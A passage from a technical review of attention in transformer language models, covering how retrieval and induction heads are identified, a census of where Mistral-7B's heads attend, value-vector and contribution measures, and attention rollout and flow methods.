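
$$\text{query score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in D}\alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

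Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 8B with 70 realistic questions about long chat histories, a measure on which a head can score well without copying anything word for word. Only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking their 32 heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, which is the test used to define the copying score. Masking the 32 heads with the highest copying scores did much less damage, so the copying score missed many of the heads that mattered most on that test.

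A likely reason is that the model gathers evidence while it reads the question, before it starts to answer. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this for models that handle both images and text. Masking retrieval heads during both reading and answering did much more damage than masking them only during answering.

Li and colleagues also corrected for attention that the evidence attracts regardless of the question. They replaced the question with "N/A", measured the attention again and subtracted the result from the original measurement. Across six models, the remaining positive score was highly concentrated, with 4.4 to 10.2 percent of heads accounting for half of it and the other half spread over the rest.

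Masking the selected heads in Qwen3-VL 8B lowered its score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 percent, and on questions about slides from 71.2 to 8.9 percent. Masking random heads lowered the scores much less, to 32.2 and 52.6 percent, but these losses of 16 and 19 points still suggest that the other heads contribute something.

Retrieval can also draw on far more text than the short target of a needle test. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a head that attended from the word "Galápagos" to related words throughout a long passage. About 8,000 tokens accounted for 90 percent of the head's attention, whereas in a needle test two tokens accounted for 96.6 percent. A score based on the most attended token captures little of the first case, although the head may be using more of the content there.

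### Copying words and copying meaning

Translating a word requires its meaning but not its exact tokens, so a head can help translate without copying literally. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that specialise in translation. They call these concept induction heads, and call the ordinary kind token induction heads.

To find concept heads, the researchers used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model read a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same series again. They recorded each head's output at the end of the second series, just before "w" was due, and inserted it into another run whose first half contained different tokens, so there was nothing to copy. If this raised the probability of "ax" at the following position, the head had apparently carried information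 about more than the next token. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

The two rankings shared few top heads. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to "window", the next token to be copied, while concept heads attended to the end of the word, where the model stores the word's full meaning. A position can hold information for a head to read beyond the identity of its token, as when a comma stores sentiment.

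Feucht and colleagues then removed the top heads of each kind in Llama 2 7B and tested the model on lists of words:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | largely unaffected |
| Copying English words | largely unaffected | largely unaffected |
| Translating, finding synonyms or antonyms | largely unaffected | much worse |

The model can still copy English words after either kind of head is removed, because it can copy them by token or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, about 3 percent of the total, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". After the same removal, Llama 3 8B rewrote a program loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

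Llama 3 and OLMo 2 showed much the same division as Llama 2, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The division was weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with meaning.

Concept heads do badly on the copying score because it gives credit only when the attended token matches the token the model produces. A head that attends to the end of "windowpane" while the model produces "window" gets no credit. A head that always attends to the last token of a three-token word could get credit for at most one of the three. A head that helps translate a French word into English would usually get no credit.

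### A changing set of heads

The set of active heads also changes from token to token, which an average over hundreds of tests doesn't show. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion separately to each token of the answer, with random strings as needles. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met the criterion for an average token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 20 and 415 out of 1,152.

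The second figure can only grow as the test gets longer, and it includes heads that may have attended to the right token by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore masked the active heads at each step and had the model produce the token again. Llama's needle accuracy collapsed, falling far more than when they masked the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. This comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it after seeing which token the model was about to produce. It still shows that the fixed list omits heads that are important at particular moments.

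The set of retrieval heads also changes with the task and text length. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that retrieval scores from question answering had little similarity to scores from a task that required citing documents. In the image-and-text models, about 71 percent of the top heads for text retrieval at 8,000 tokens were still among the top heads at 128,000. The heads selected at 8,000 tokens were still important in long texts, since masking them in Qwen3-VL 8B reduced text retrieval accuracy to 9.1 percent at 100,000 tokens or more.

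Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, describe retrieval behaviour as highly stable and use a single long text to rank the heads. The two findings can both be true if some heads retrieve often enough to rank high on almost any text, while many others retrieve only occasionally.

### Retrieval heads and streaming heads

Engineers care about the distinction because long texts use a lot of memory. Llama 3 8B needs at least 137 gigabytes to store the keys and values of one million tokens. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) saves memory by storing the keys and values of the whole text for only some heads. For the others, called streaming heads, it stores only those of the first few tokens, which serve as sinks, and the most recent ones.

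They define a retrieval head by its effect: restricting it to sinks and recent tokens must significantly change the model's output. To find such heads, they mix the results of full and restricted attention,

$$\text{output} = g \cdot \text{full} + (1-g)\cdot \text{restricted}$$

and train only the number $g$ for each head. Training penalises large values of $g$ but also penalises changes in the model's final vectors while it recalls ten hidden passphrases. A head keeps a high $g$ only if the model needs its access to distant text. This takes account of the values a head reads, which a score based on attention weights ignores.

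A Llama 2 model performed about as well as before on the needle test when only 25 percent of its heads kept the whole text, and a Llama 3 model did so with 50 percent. These percentages are settings that worked, and they don't measure how many heads naturally form a distinct group. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) describes the cut-off as a predefined quantile of the trained values.

The larger figure for Llama 3 partly reflects how it stores keys and values. Four heads share each set, so all four must keep the full text if any one of them needs it. If 16 percent of heads, scattered at random, needed distant text, half of the groups would contain at least one such head. The table compares shares for two closely related models under different definitions.

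| What counts | Model | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the needle token at an average step | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% of heads | Lin and colleagues |
| Average copying score of at least 0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% of heads | Ma and Okazaki |
| Copies a needle token at least once | Llama 3.1 8B | 23% of heads | Lin and colleagues |
| Keeps the whole text in memory | Llama 3 8B | 50% of groups | Xiao and colleagues |

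Zhou and colleagues let 15 percent of the heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models read the whole text and limited the rest to four sink tokens and the latest 8,192 tokens. After brief additional training, one of these models scored 85.5 on a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks with 64,000-token texts, compared with 86.2 for the original. An earlier method that gave the same share of heads full access, but used no additional training, scored 85.1, so the training explains little of the result at this length.

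This is good evidence that a small share of heads can do nearly all the copying from far back. It doesn't show that the other 85 percent don't use content, because a head restricted to 8,192 tokens can still attend to several thousand words. Within that window, it can link "sank" to "storm", carry the topic of the last few pages, or run induction on a name from an earlier paragraph. The needle test wouldn't measure any of this if the needle lay outside the window.

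## A count over every head of one model

The studies described so far each looked for one kind of attention. Oskin sorted all of the attention in one model, Mistral-7B, into categories. He took 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels and recorded where each of the model's 1,024 heads attended at half of the positions in these passages, 102,400 in all. This gave about 105 million readings, one for each head at each position.

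### How the census sorts attention

Oskin first sets aside the sinks, which he defines broadly to include the start marker, the first 64 positions of each passage, every line break, and any token that takes more than 5 percent of the passage's attention. He then assigns the remaining attention to twelve operations (his table lists thirteen), mostly by how far back the attended token is.

In "the storm sank the ferry", for example, attention from "ferry" to "sank" counts as reading two to eight tokens back. Attention to "sank" from a position 200 tokens later would count as far content, and attention to "the" from there would fall into a leftover category for far function tokens. A few patterns have their own categories, such as attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token.

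The table merges some of the smaller operations. The last column, calculated from Oskin's figures, includes the sinks in the total.

| Where the attention goes | Share without sinks | Share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks | | 59.8% |
| The reading position itself | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Previous token | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% | 5.1% |
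| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Induction: the token after the last occurrence of the current one | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Copying: an earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Structure: sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% | 2.3% |

Excluding the sinks, 52.5 percent of the attention stays within 64 tokens. This mix barely changes with depth. In every group of layers, local reading accounts for between 48 and 57 percent, and far content for 18 or 19 percent. The sinks' share varies much more, from 35–39 percent in layers 0 and 13 to 84 percent in layer 2.

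Sinks take 59.8 percent of the attention, but most heads usually attend to other tokens as well. Oskin counts a head as abstaining at a position if at least 90 percent of its attention goes to sinks. The median head abstains at only 3.8 percent of positions, though a quarter of the heads abstain at 22.6 percent or more. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), which tested heads by switching them off, found that a little over 12 percent were inactive on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 59.8 percent, because it counts whole heads in several models, while the census measures attention in one.

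### From 1.6 percent to 48 percent

The same dataset supports very different headlines about how much attention Mistral-7B devotes to distant content:

| What the headline counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Heads that give far content more than any other operation | 48% (490 heads) |
| Far content's share of attention, without sinks | 18.4% |
| Far content's share of all attention | 7.4% |
| Heads chosen for the best result in a prediction test | 1.6% (16 heads) |

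The 48 percent is high partly because the census splits local attention into five operations. Suppose a head gives 23 percent of its non-sink attention to far content, 17 percent to far function tokens and 60 percent to nearby tokens. If the five local operations get 8, 9, 20, 8 and 15 percent, far content is the leading operation, even though nearby tokens get more than twice as much attention as far content.

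Real heads are about this mixed. In the median head, the leading operation accounts for 23 percent of non-sink attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. When he merged the operations into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local attention with attention to far content and far function tokens. No head attended almost purely to far content.

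Even the 18.4 percent of attention that goes to distant content may overstate how much the model selects it. Far function tokens get nearly as much, 17.3 percent, and function words make up roughly half of English text, so attention beyond 64 tokens hardly favours content overall. This attention is also spread thinly. At position 1,500, the far region holds about 1,370 tokens, excluding the first 64, compared with 65 nearby ones. Some of the far-content share could be faint background attention over hundreds of words rather than selection.

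Oskin interprets the attention on far function tokens as idle, because it comes mostly from heads in the first layer and doesn't help predict the model's output. Part of the attention on far content could also be idle. To find out whether any of it is useful, he tested what it can predict.

### Predicting the model's next word

The test uses a simple copying rule to predict the next token from attention. Suppose "Ines Okafor" appears several times in a passage from a novel, and the model has just read "Ines" again. The rule predicts the token that followed whichever earlier "Ines" a chosen group of heads attends to. The prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's own most likely next token, even if the novel continues differently.

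Oskin added this rule to a fixed forecaster that uses only the words of the text, and measured how much more often the combination agreed with the model. He chose 16 heads, which he calls reader heads, on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment. He chose 13 of the heads both times, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin identifies them with the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues.

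The reader heads raised agreement by 1.56 percentage points in one direction and 1.60 in the other. In the first test, that is about 3,700 of 237,568 positions. The rule made a prediction at 20 percent of positions and was right at 47 percent of those, or about 22,000. The gain is much smaller, presumably because the basic forecaster was already right at most of them.

To check whether attention was needed at all, Oskin kept the copying rule but changed how it picks the earlier occurrence:

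| How the rule picks the earlier occurrence | Gain, first test | Gain, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Attention of all 1,024 heads, without sinks | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Latest occurrence | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Occurrence with the most frequent next token | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Random occurrence | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Four more elaborate rules that used only the text gained between 0.83 and 0.96 points, or 53 to 60 percent of what the reader heads gained. But when Oskin added the reader heads to the best of these rules, agreement rose by another 0.90 and 0.94 points, so the heads' attention contains information that the text-only rules miss. Adding up the attention of all 1,024 heads worked much worse than using 16, which suggests that totals over a whole model can hide the useful part.

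A text-only rule that picks the occurrence preceded by the longest matching run of words agreed with the reader heads about half the time. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the text-only rule was wrong. In these cases, the word just before the occurrence the heads picked usually differed from the word just before the current position. For example, after "to pay the", the heads picked "to tell the" from the same scene, where the next word was "coach". Oskin concludes that the heads also choose by content. He adds that these cases have little overlap by construction, and that he didn't measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates.

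Longer matches attract more attention. Oskin compared a head's attention to a token with its average attention at the same distance. Across all heads, a token gets 1.7 times the average if the token before it matches the current one, 3.8 times if the two tokens before it match the latest two, and 4.6 times if three or more match. In one reader head in layer 18, it gets 21, 176 and 147 times the average. Induction in this model thus responds to whole phrases as well as single tokens.

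Retrieval depends more on matching the exact word as the distance grows. In a separate experiment, Oskin hid codes in long texts and asked for them using either the word attached to the code or a description that shared no content word with the hidden sentence. At 1,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 95 percent of the questions that used a description. At 32,000 tokens, it answered 6 of 81, compared with 72 of 81 when the question used the exact word. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, had the same problem at 128,000 tokens, where it answered none of 82 questions by description and 77 by word.

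### What the prediction test leaves out

The prediction test doesn't establish the value of the 18.4 percent. The reader heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, which the census counts as copying. One of them gives 51 percent of its attention to tokens that follow a match, which is induction. The occurrences they pick are sometimes close. When the heads beat the longest-match rule, the median distance was 72 tokens in one test and 127 in the other, and a tenth of the distances were at most 13 and 17 tokens, respectively. The gain therefore measures the value of copying in 16 heads, over short and long distances. Most of the attention on far content goes to other words, and a copying rule can't show whether that attention supplies a topic or the meaning of an earlier event.

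The test is also biased against local attention. Copying rules built from the heads that attend most to the current token, the previous token or the tokens 9 to 16 back gained at most 0.08 points. Rules for the band from 17 to 64 tokens back gained 0.29 and 0.27 points, less than the best rule without attention. But a previous-token head can matter without predicting anything directly, because induction heads depend on it. Oskin likewise describes local attention as gathering information that the model might use.

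He didn't remove any of the reader heads to see whether the model's predictions changed, so he says his identification of their role rests on behaviour alone. Attention mass can't substitute for that test. In another model, *Deneb-Vritra* compared the attention each of 448 heads gave to a label's name with the effect of neutralising that head, and found a correlation of 0.01.

### Choices that move the shares

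Counting nearby content words as local attention probably lowers the content share more than any other choice. Nearby tokens, excluding the reading position itself, receive 45.3 percent of the non-sink attention. The census doesn't report how much of that goes to content words, but if half did, near and far content together would receive about 41 percent of the non-sink attention, or 16.5 percent of all attention.

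The broad definition of sinks shifts the count in the same direction. Oskin found that at layer 2 the start marker's vector is 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first line break's is 712 times as long. Later line breaks have vectors of ordinary length, but the census counts them as sinks too. *House of Cards* (2024) also finds that Mistral-7B's sinks are the first token and the first delimiter, which is a full stop in its example.

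Most of the first 64 positions hold ordinary words from a novel. If a head retrieves a character's name from one of these positions, the census counts the retrieval as idle attention. Because of the 5 percent threshold, the census could also count attention to a name retrieved throughout a passage as idle, although the name would need to receive about 100 times its even share of attention.

There is good evidence that the strongest sinks are idle. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tried to identify a text's topic from the vectors at individual positions in Mistral-7B and two other models. At the most attended positions, it did no better than chance. Oskin also spread the attention that some heads gave to sinks over the latest 64 tokens. In the two layers he reports, this did more damage than switching the heads off, so the attention on sinks was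 keeping them from adding noise. These results justify excluding the start marker, but not every word in the first 64 positions.

Oskin notes that the sink share and the far-content category also depend on the length of the passages. Mistral-7B can handle 32,768 tokens, but no head in the census could read more than 2,047 tokens back. In a separate experiment with documents of about 8,000 tokens, he reports a sink share of 45.9 percent, though possibly under a narrower definition.

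Some heads also perform functions that novels rarely require. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 on repeated random sequences and classed 16 of its 144 heads, or 11 percent, as induction heads. In the census, which used a different model, induction gets 3.4 percent of the non-sink attention. The first figure counts heads that can perform induction, while the second measures how much attention goes to induction in novels, where long repetitions are rare.

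### Other counts of whole models

Some studies sort attention by word class at any distance, which would add nearby content words back to the content total. *LayerCake* (2025) did this for questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention to words that carry concepts then rose until layer 16 and declined afterward, while function words received little throughout. This seems to conflict with the stable mix in the census, but *LayerCake* measured attention only from the position where the model was about to begin its answer, and it didn't separate near words from far ones.

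*Integral Transformer* (2025) also groups tokens into content words, function words, punctuation with special tokens, and a remainder. It averages the attention to each group and then applies a softmax to the four averages so that they sum to 1. The results therefore aren't the groups' actual shares of attention. If the four groups had received 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent of the attention, the softmax would turn those figures into 35, 23, 22 and 20 percent.

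A study's picture of what heads are like can depend on whether it includes sinks. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write short programs that imitate attention patterns, then found the best program for every head in four models. In the smallest GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token fitted many heads well and dominated the early layers. A few recurring programs covered most heads in Llama 3.2 3B, though often with only a moderate fit. These heads look much simpler than the diffuse heads in the census.

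The measure of fit explains part of the contrast. It takes the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each token, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on a word whose content it retrieves. A program that always puts 1 on the first token would score 0.8 / 1.2, or 67 percent, but miss that content entirely. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that heads with the same kind of program can differ greatly in what they do elsewhere. The census removes the sinks first, so it describes only the attention that such a program would miss.

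Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, count sinks together with local attention. They call a head local at a given position if the first 16 and the latest 112 tokens hold at least 60 percent of its attention. In the census, sinks and tokens within 64 positions together hold about 81 percent of all attention, so an average head would pass this test. Most heads could therefore count as local even in a model where 48 percent of heads have far content as their leading operation.

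Donhauser and colleagues could permanently restrict up to 60 percent of heads to those 128 tokens without lowering test scores. When they chose which heads to restrict separately at each position, the share rose to as much as 90 percent, because many heads switch between local and distant attention. The share also depended on the question. When they kept a long text in the prompt but asked for a short description of language models, which didn't require the text, almost every head outside the first layer counted as local.

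The number of heads counted as retrieving relevant text depends on the threshold, even within one experiment. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B twenty documents, only one of which was relevant to the question. Of the model's 672 heads, 2 (0.3 percent) gave the relevant document a score above 0.2, 37 (5.5 percent) above 0.1, and 113 (16.8 percent) above 0.05.

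*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) classified 97 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, or 9.5 percent, as retrieving facts on short logic problems such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is". With the parts of the problem in a different order, the number fell to 75. The prompts are a few dozen tokens long at most, so the census would count most or all of these heads' attention as local, apart from what it would set aside as sinks.

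Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, avoid both distance and word class. They first measure how much attention each kind of token usually gives to each other kind. Suppose a head at "ferry" gives "storm" 0.2, "sank" 0.2 and "near" 0.1 on average when those words are present. In a text with only these three words to read, the prediction is the same numbers rescaled to sum to 1:

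$$\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.2$$

If the head actually gives "sank" 0.8, something in this text has changed where the head reads. The method also predicts what the head will write, using the average value vector for each word. A head can therefore depart from the prediction because it attends to an unusual place, or because an ordinary place holds unusual information. An example of the second is a comma that has collected the sentiment of a film review. The census would record that comma only as a function token or a nearby token.

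Adler and colleagues ranked heads by the size of this departure, and heads already known to help models learn from examples in the prompt clustered near the top. But some positional heads also ranked high, because the average for a pair of words does not reflect where those words appear in a particular text.

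## What attention weights leave out

Most of the counts so far add up attention weights. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and value vectors differ in length and direction, so equal weights can deliver different amounts of information.

### Short and long value vectors

Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.10 to "storm", whose value vector has length 5. Multiplying each weight by its vector's length gives 0.09 for the first token and 0.50 for "storm", so "storm" supplies about 85 percent of the total with a tenth of the attention. If we counted only attention weights, we would call this head 90 percent idle, even though most of its output comes from a content word.

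Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds to a head's output:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $b^V$ is a learned constant that BERT adds to each value. The measure includes the output projection $W^O$ because that matrix can also stretch or shrink a vector.

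"Attention is Not Only a Weight" measures how much a token contributes by the length of its vector after multiplication by the attention weight. It applies this measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages in which Clark and colleagues found that separators get more than half of the attention in some layers. By this measure, separators contributed little. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be before weighting, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that attention to separators is mostly idle.

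Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through their values, so counting attention mass by word class would overstate how much function words contribute to its heads' output.

Attention in translation models can be checked independently because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. Kobayashi and colleagues matched words in a German-to-English model in two ways, first by picking the German word with the largest attention weight and then by picking the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using weights and 25.0 percent using vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0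 percent.

To study attention sinks, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with the median length in the same head. In five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, the typical ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. However, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some sinks have long value vectors and can dominate a head's output, so heavy attention to a sink isn't always idle.

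The first token can also be a head's largest single contributor despite its short vector. With a weight of 0.9 and a length of 0.1, it contributes 0.09. A hundred other tokens, each with a weight of 0.001 and a length of 1, contribute 0.001 each but 0.1 together. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by the position that most often made the largest single contribution. That position was the current token in 5.8 to 17.2 percent of heads. In the others, either it was the sink or no position stood out. These percentages don't show how much the sink contributes in total.

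### Values that cancel

Adding up the lengths of vectors gives the length of their sum only if they all point the same way. If two words each get a weight of 0.5 and have the value vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 0), each contributes a vector of length 2, but the two cancel and the head's output is zero.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by measuring how far each token's vector points along the final output. If $o_i$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer at position $i$, one token's contribution through one head is

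$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

The contributions of all tokens through all heads sum to 1, and a token whose vector points against the output has a negative contribution. Suppose "storm" adds (3, 0), "sank" adds (0, 1) and "the" adds (−1, 0). The output is (2, 1), whose squared length is 5.

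| Token | Vector added | Share of summed length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | (3, 0) | 60% | 1.2 |
| sank | (0, 1) | 20% | 0.2 |
| the | (−1, 0) | 20% | −0.4 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 70.8 percent of the attention but accounted for only 14.2 percent of the contribution. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 63.2 and 24.3 percent. The paper lists the same figures for a 3-billion-parameter model as for Llama 3.1 8B, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

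Direction also matters for ordinary tokens. Among tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 45 percent of the variation in contribution. Multiplying the weights by length raised this to 58 percent, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83 percent. Cancellation therefore accounts for much of what a measure based on lengths misses.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contributions identify the tokens that a model needs. They ranked tokens by several measures and set the value vectors of the highest or lowest to zero. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, contributions predicted the damage better than raw weights or lengths did. The main test excluded sinks from removal. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed as well, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. They conclude that attention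 wrongly ranks sinks as the most important tokens, but the collapse also suggests that the models depend heavily on their sinks, even though sinks contribute little to the output.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Perplexity rose steadily as Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. If the vector were too short to matter, shrinking it further should have had little effect.

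Their explanation is that the first token's value opposes the others. Its cosine with other tokens' values averages about −0.2, while those values have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. As a result, a head can write less by dividing its attention than by giving it all to the first token. Suppose the first token's value has length 0.2 and the rest of the attention is spread evenly over many words whose values have length 1. With these cosines and a weight of $\alpha$ on the first token, the length of the output is approximately

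$$\sqrt{0.04\,\alpha^2 - 0.08\,\alpha(1-\alpha) + 0.2\,(1-\alpha)^2}$$

The head's output has a length of 0.2 when the first token has all the attention, but only 0.14 when it has 75 percent. A count by word class would divide the remaining 25 percent, which falls on ordinary words, between content and grammar, although in this example it helps keep the output as short as possible. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar pattern in real heads, where the output was shortest when the sink's weight was well below 1.

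Models don't necessarily need this cancellation. Gu and colleagues trained small models with an extra sink, and the models predicted equally well when the sink's value was fixed at zero. Llama 3.1 8B learned to use a sink with a nonzero value, and removing that value after training disrupts whatever computations depend on it.

Low weights can also understate a token's influence. In models that handle both images and text, *Focus Matters* (2026) found that weakly attended tokens influenced the heads' output more than their small share of attention would suggest, though they didn't dominate it.

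### Tracing attention back to the input

Even a correct measure of how much a position contributes does not show which tokens the information came from, because by the middle layers that position holds information from many tokens. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a token's direct influence on a later position from its indirect influence through the tokens in between.

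Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the original tokens. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$. It then mixes this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

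$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Suppose a two-layer model processes the tokens "storm", "sank" and "ferry". In the first layer, "sank" gives 0.8 of its attention to "storm" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "ferry" gives 0.9 to "sank" and 0.1 to itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves the weight from "ferry" to "sank" to 0.45 and the weight from "sank" to "storm" to 0.4. The contribution of "storm" to "ferry" under rollout is therefore 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

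The other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to "ferry". The narrowest pipe limits each path, so "storm" gets 0.40.

| Credit at "ferry" | storm | sank | ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the second layer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The flows add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each one separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

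They tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They measured how much each word mattered by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, where they measured importance by the output's sensitivity to small changes in each word's vector. The last-layer correlations there were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

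Both of these models attend in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the two methods will favour early tokens in left-to-right models. Attention sinks make this much worse. Suppose every position gives the first token 70 percent of its attention in every layer. Rollout halves this to 35 percent and assigns that share of the remaining credit to the first token at each layer. The credit stays there because the first position can attend only to itself. After ten layers, the first token has 98.7 percent of the credit, regardless of the text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, where rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences.

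Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, measured the consequences in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 350 questions about short passages and checked how well each method ranked the words of the answer above the rest of the passage. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, rollout scored 0.147 and random guessing 0.113. Their method, which also uses only attention weights, scored 0.601. It takes the strongest head for each token in each layer instead of averaging the heads, then multiplies these maxima across layers. The weights evidently contain information about the answer's location that rollout obscures by averaging and mixing.

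Rollout can also give a wrong estimate of how much mixing takes place. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) applies it to DINOv2-L, an image model with 24 layers, and measures mixing with a coefficient that is 0 if all positions draw on the same mixture of inputs and 1 if at least two positions have no inputs in common. DINOv2-L's vectors are good enough to label individual pixels, but rollout averaged over 512 images gave 0.0022, which implies that the model can hardly distinguish one part of an image from another. Rollout ignores the value vectors, the feedforward networks and normalisation, and it always gives attention and the residual stream equal weight.

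Flow has a theoretical advantage over rollout because it can meet the conditions of the Shapley value, a standard from game theory for dividing a total fairly among players, while rollout cannot. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) proves this for flow. But the total being divided is the flow itself, so the proof doesn't establish that a token with more flow has more effect on the answer.

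### Splitting an attention score into features

Rollout and flow estimate how much of a token reaches a position, but not which information about the token arrives. Researchers can find this out by breaking the vector at each position into features, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found "Russia" and "speak Chinese" features. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues used features to explain why heads attend where they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

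Their method relies on the fact that a score multiplies a query by a key, and both are linear in the vectors at their positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \frac{u_a W^Q (W^K)^{\top} u_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{remainder}$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are the strengths of feature $a$ at the reading position and feature $b$ at the attended position, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. The remainder includes learned constants and anything the features don't capture. In models with rotary encoding, the product also depends on the distance between the two positions.

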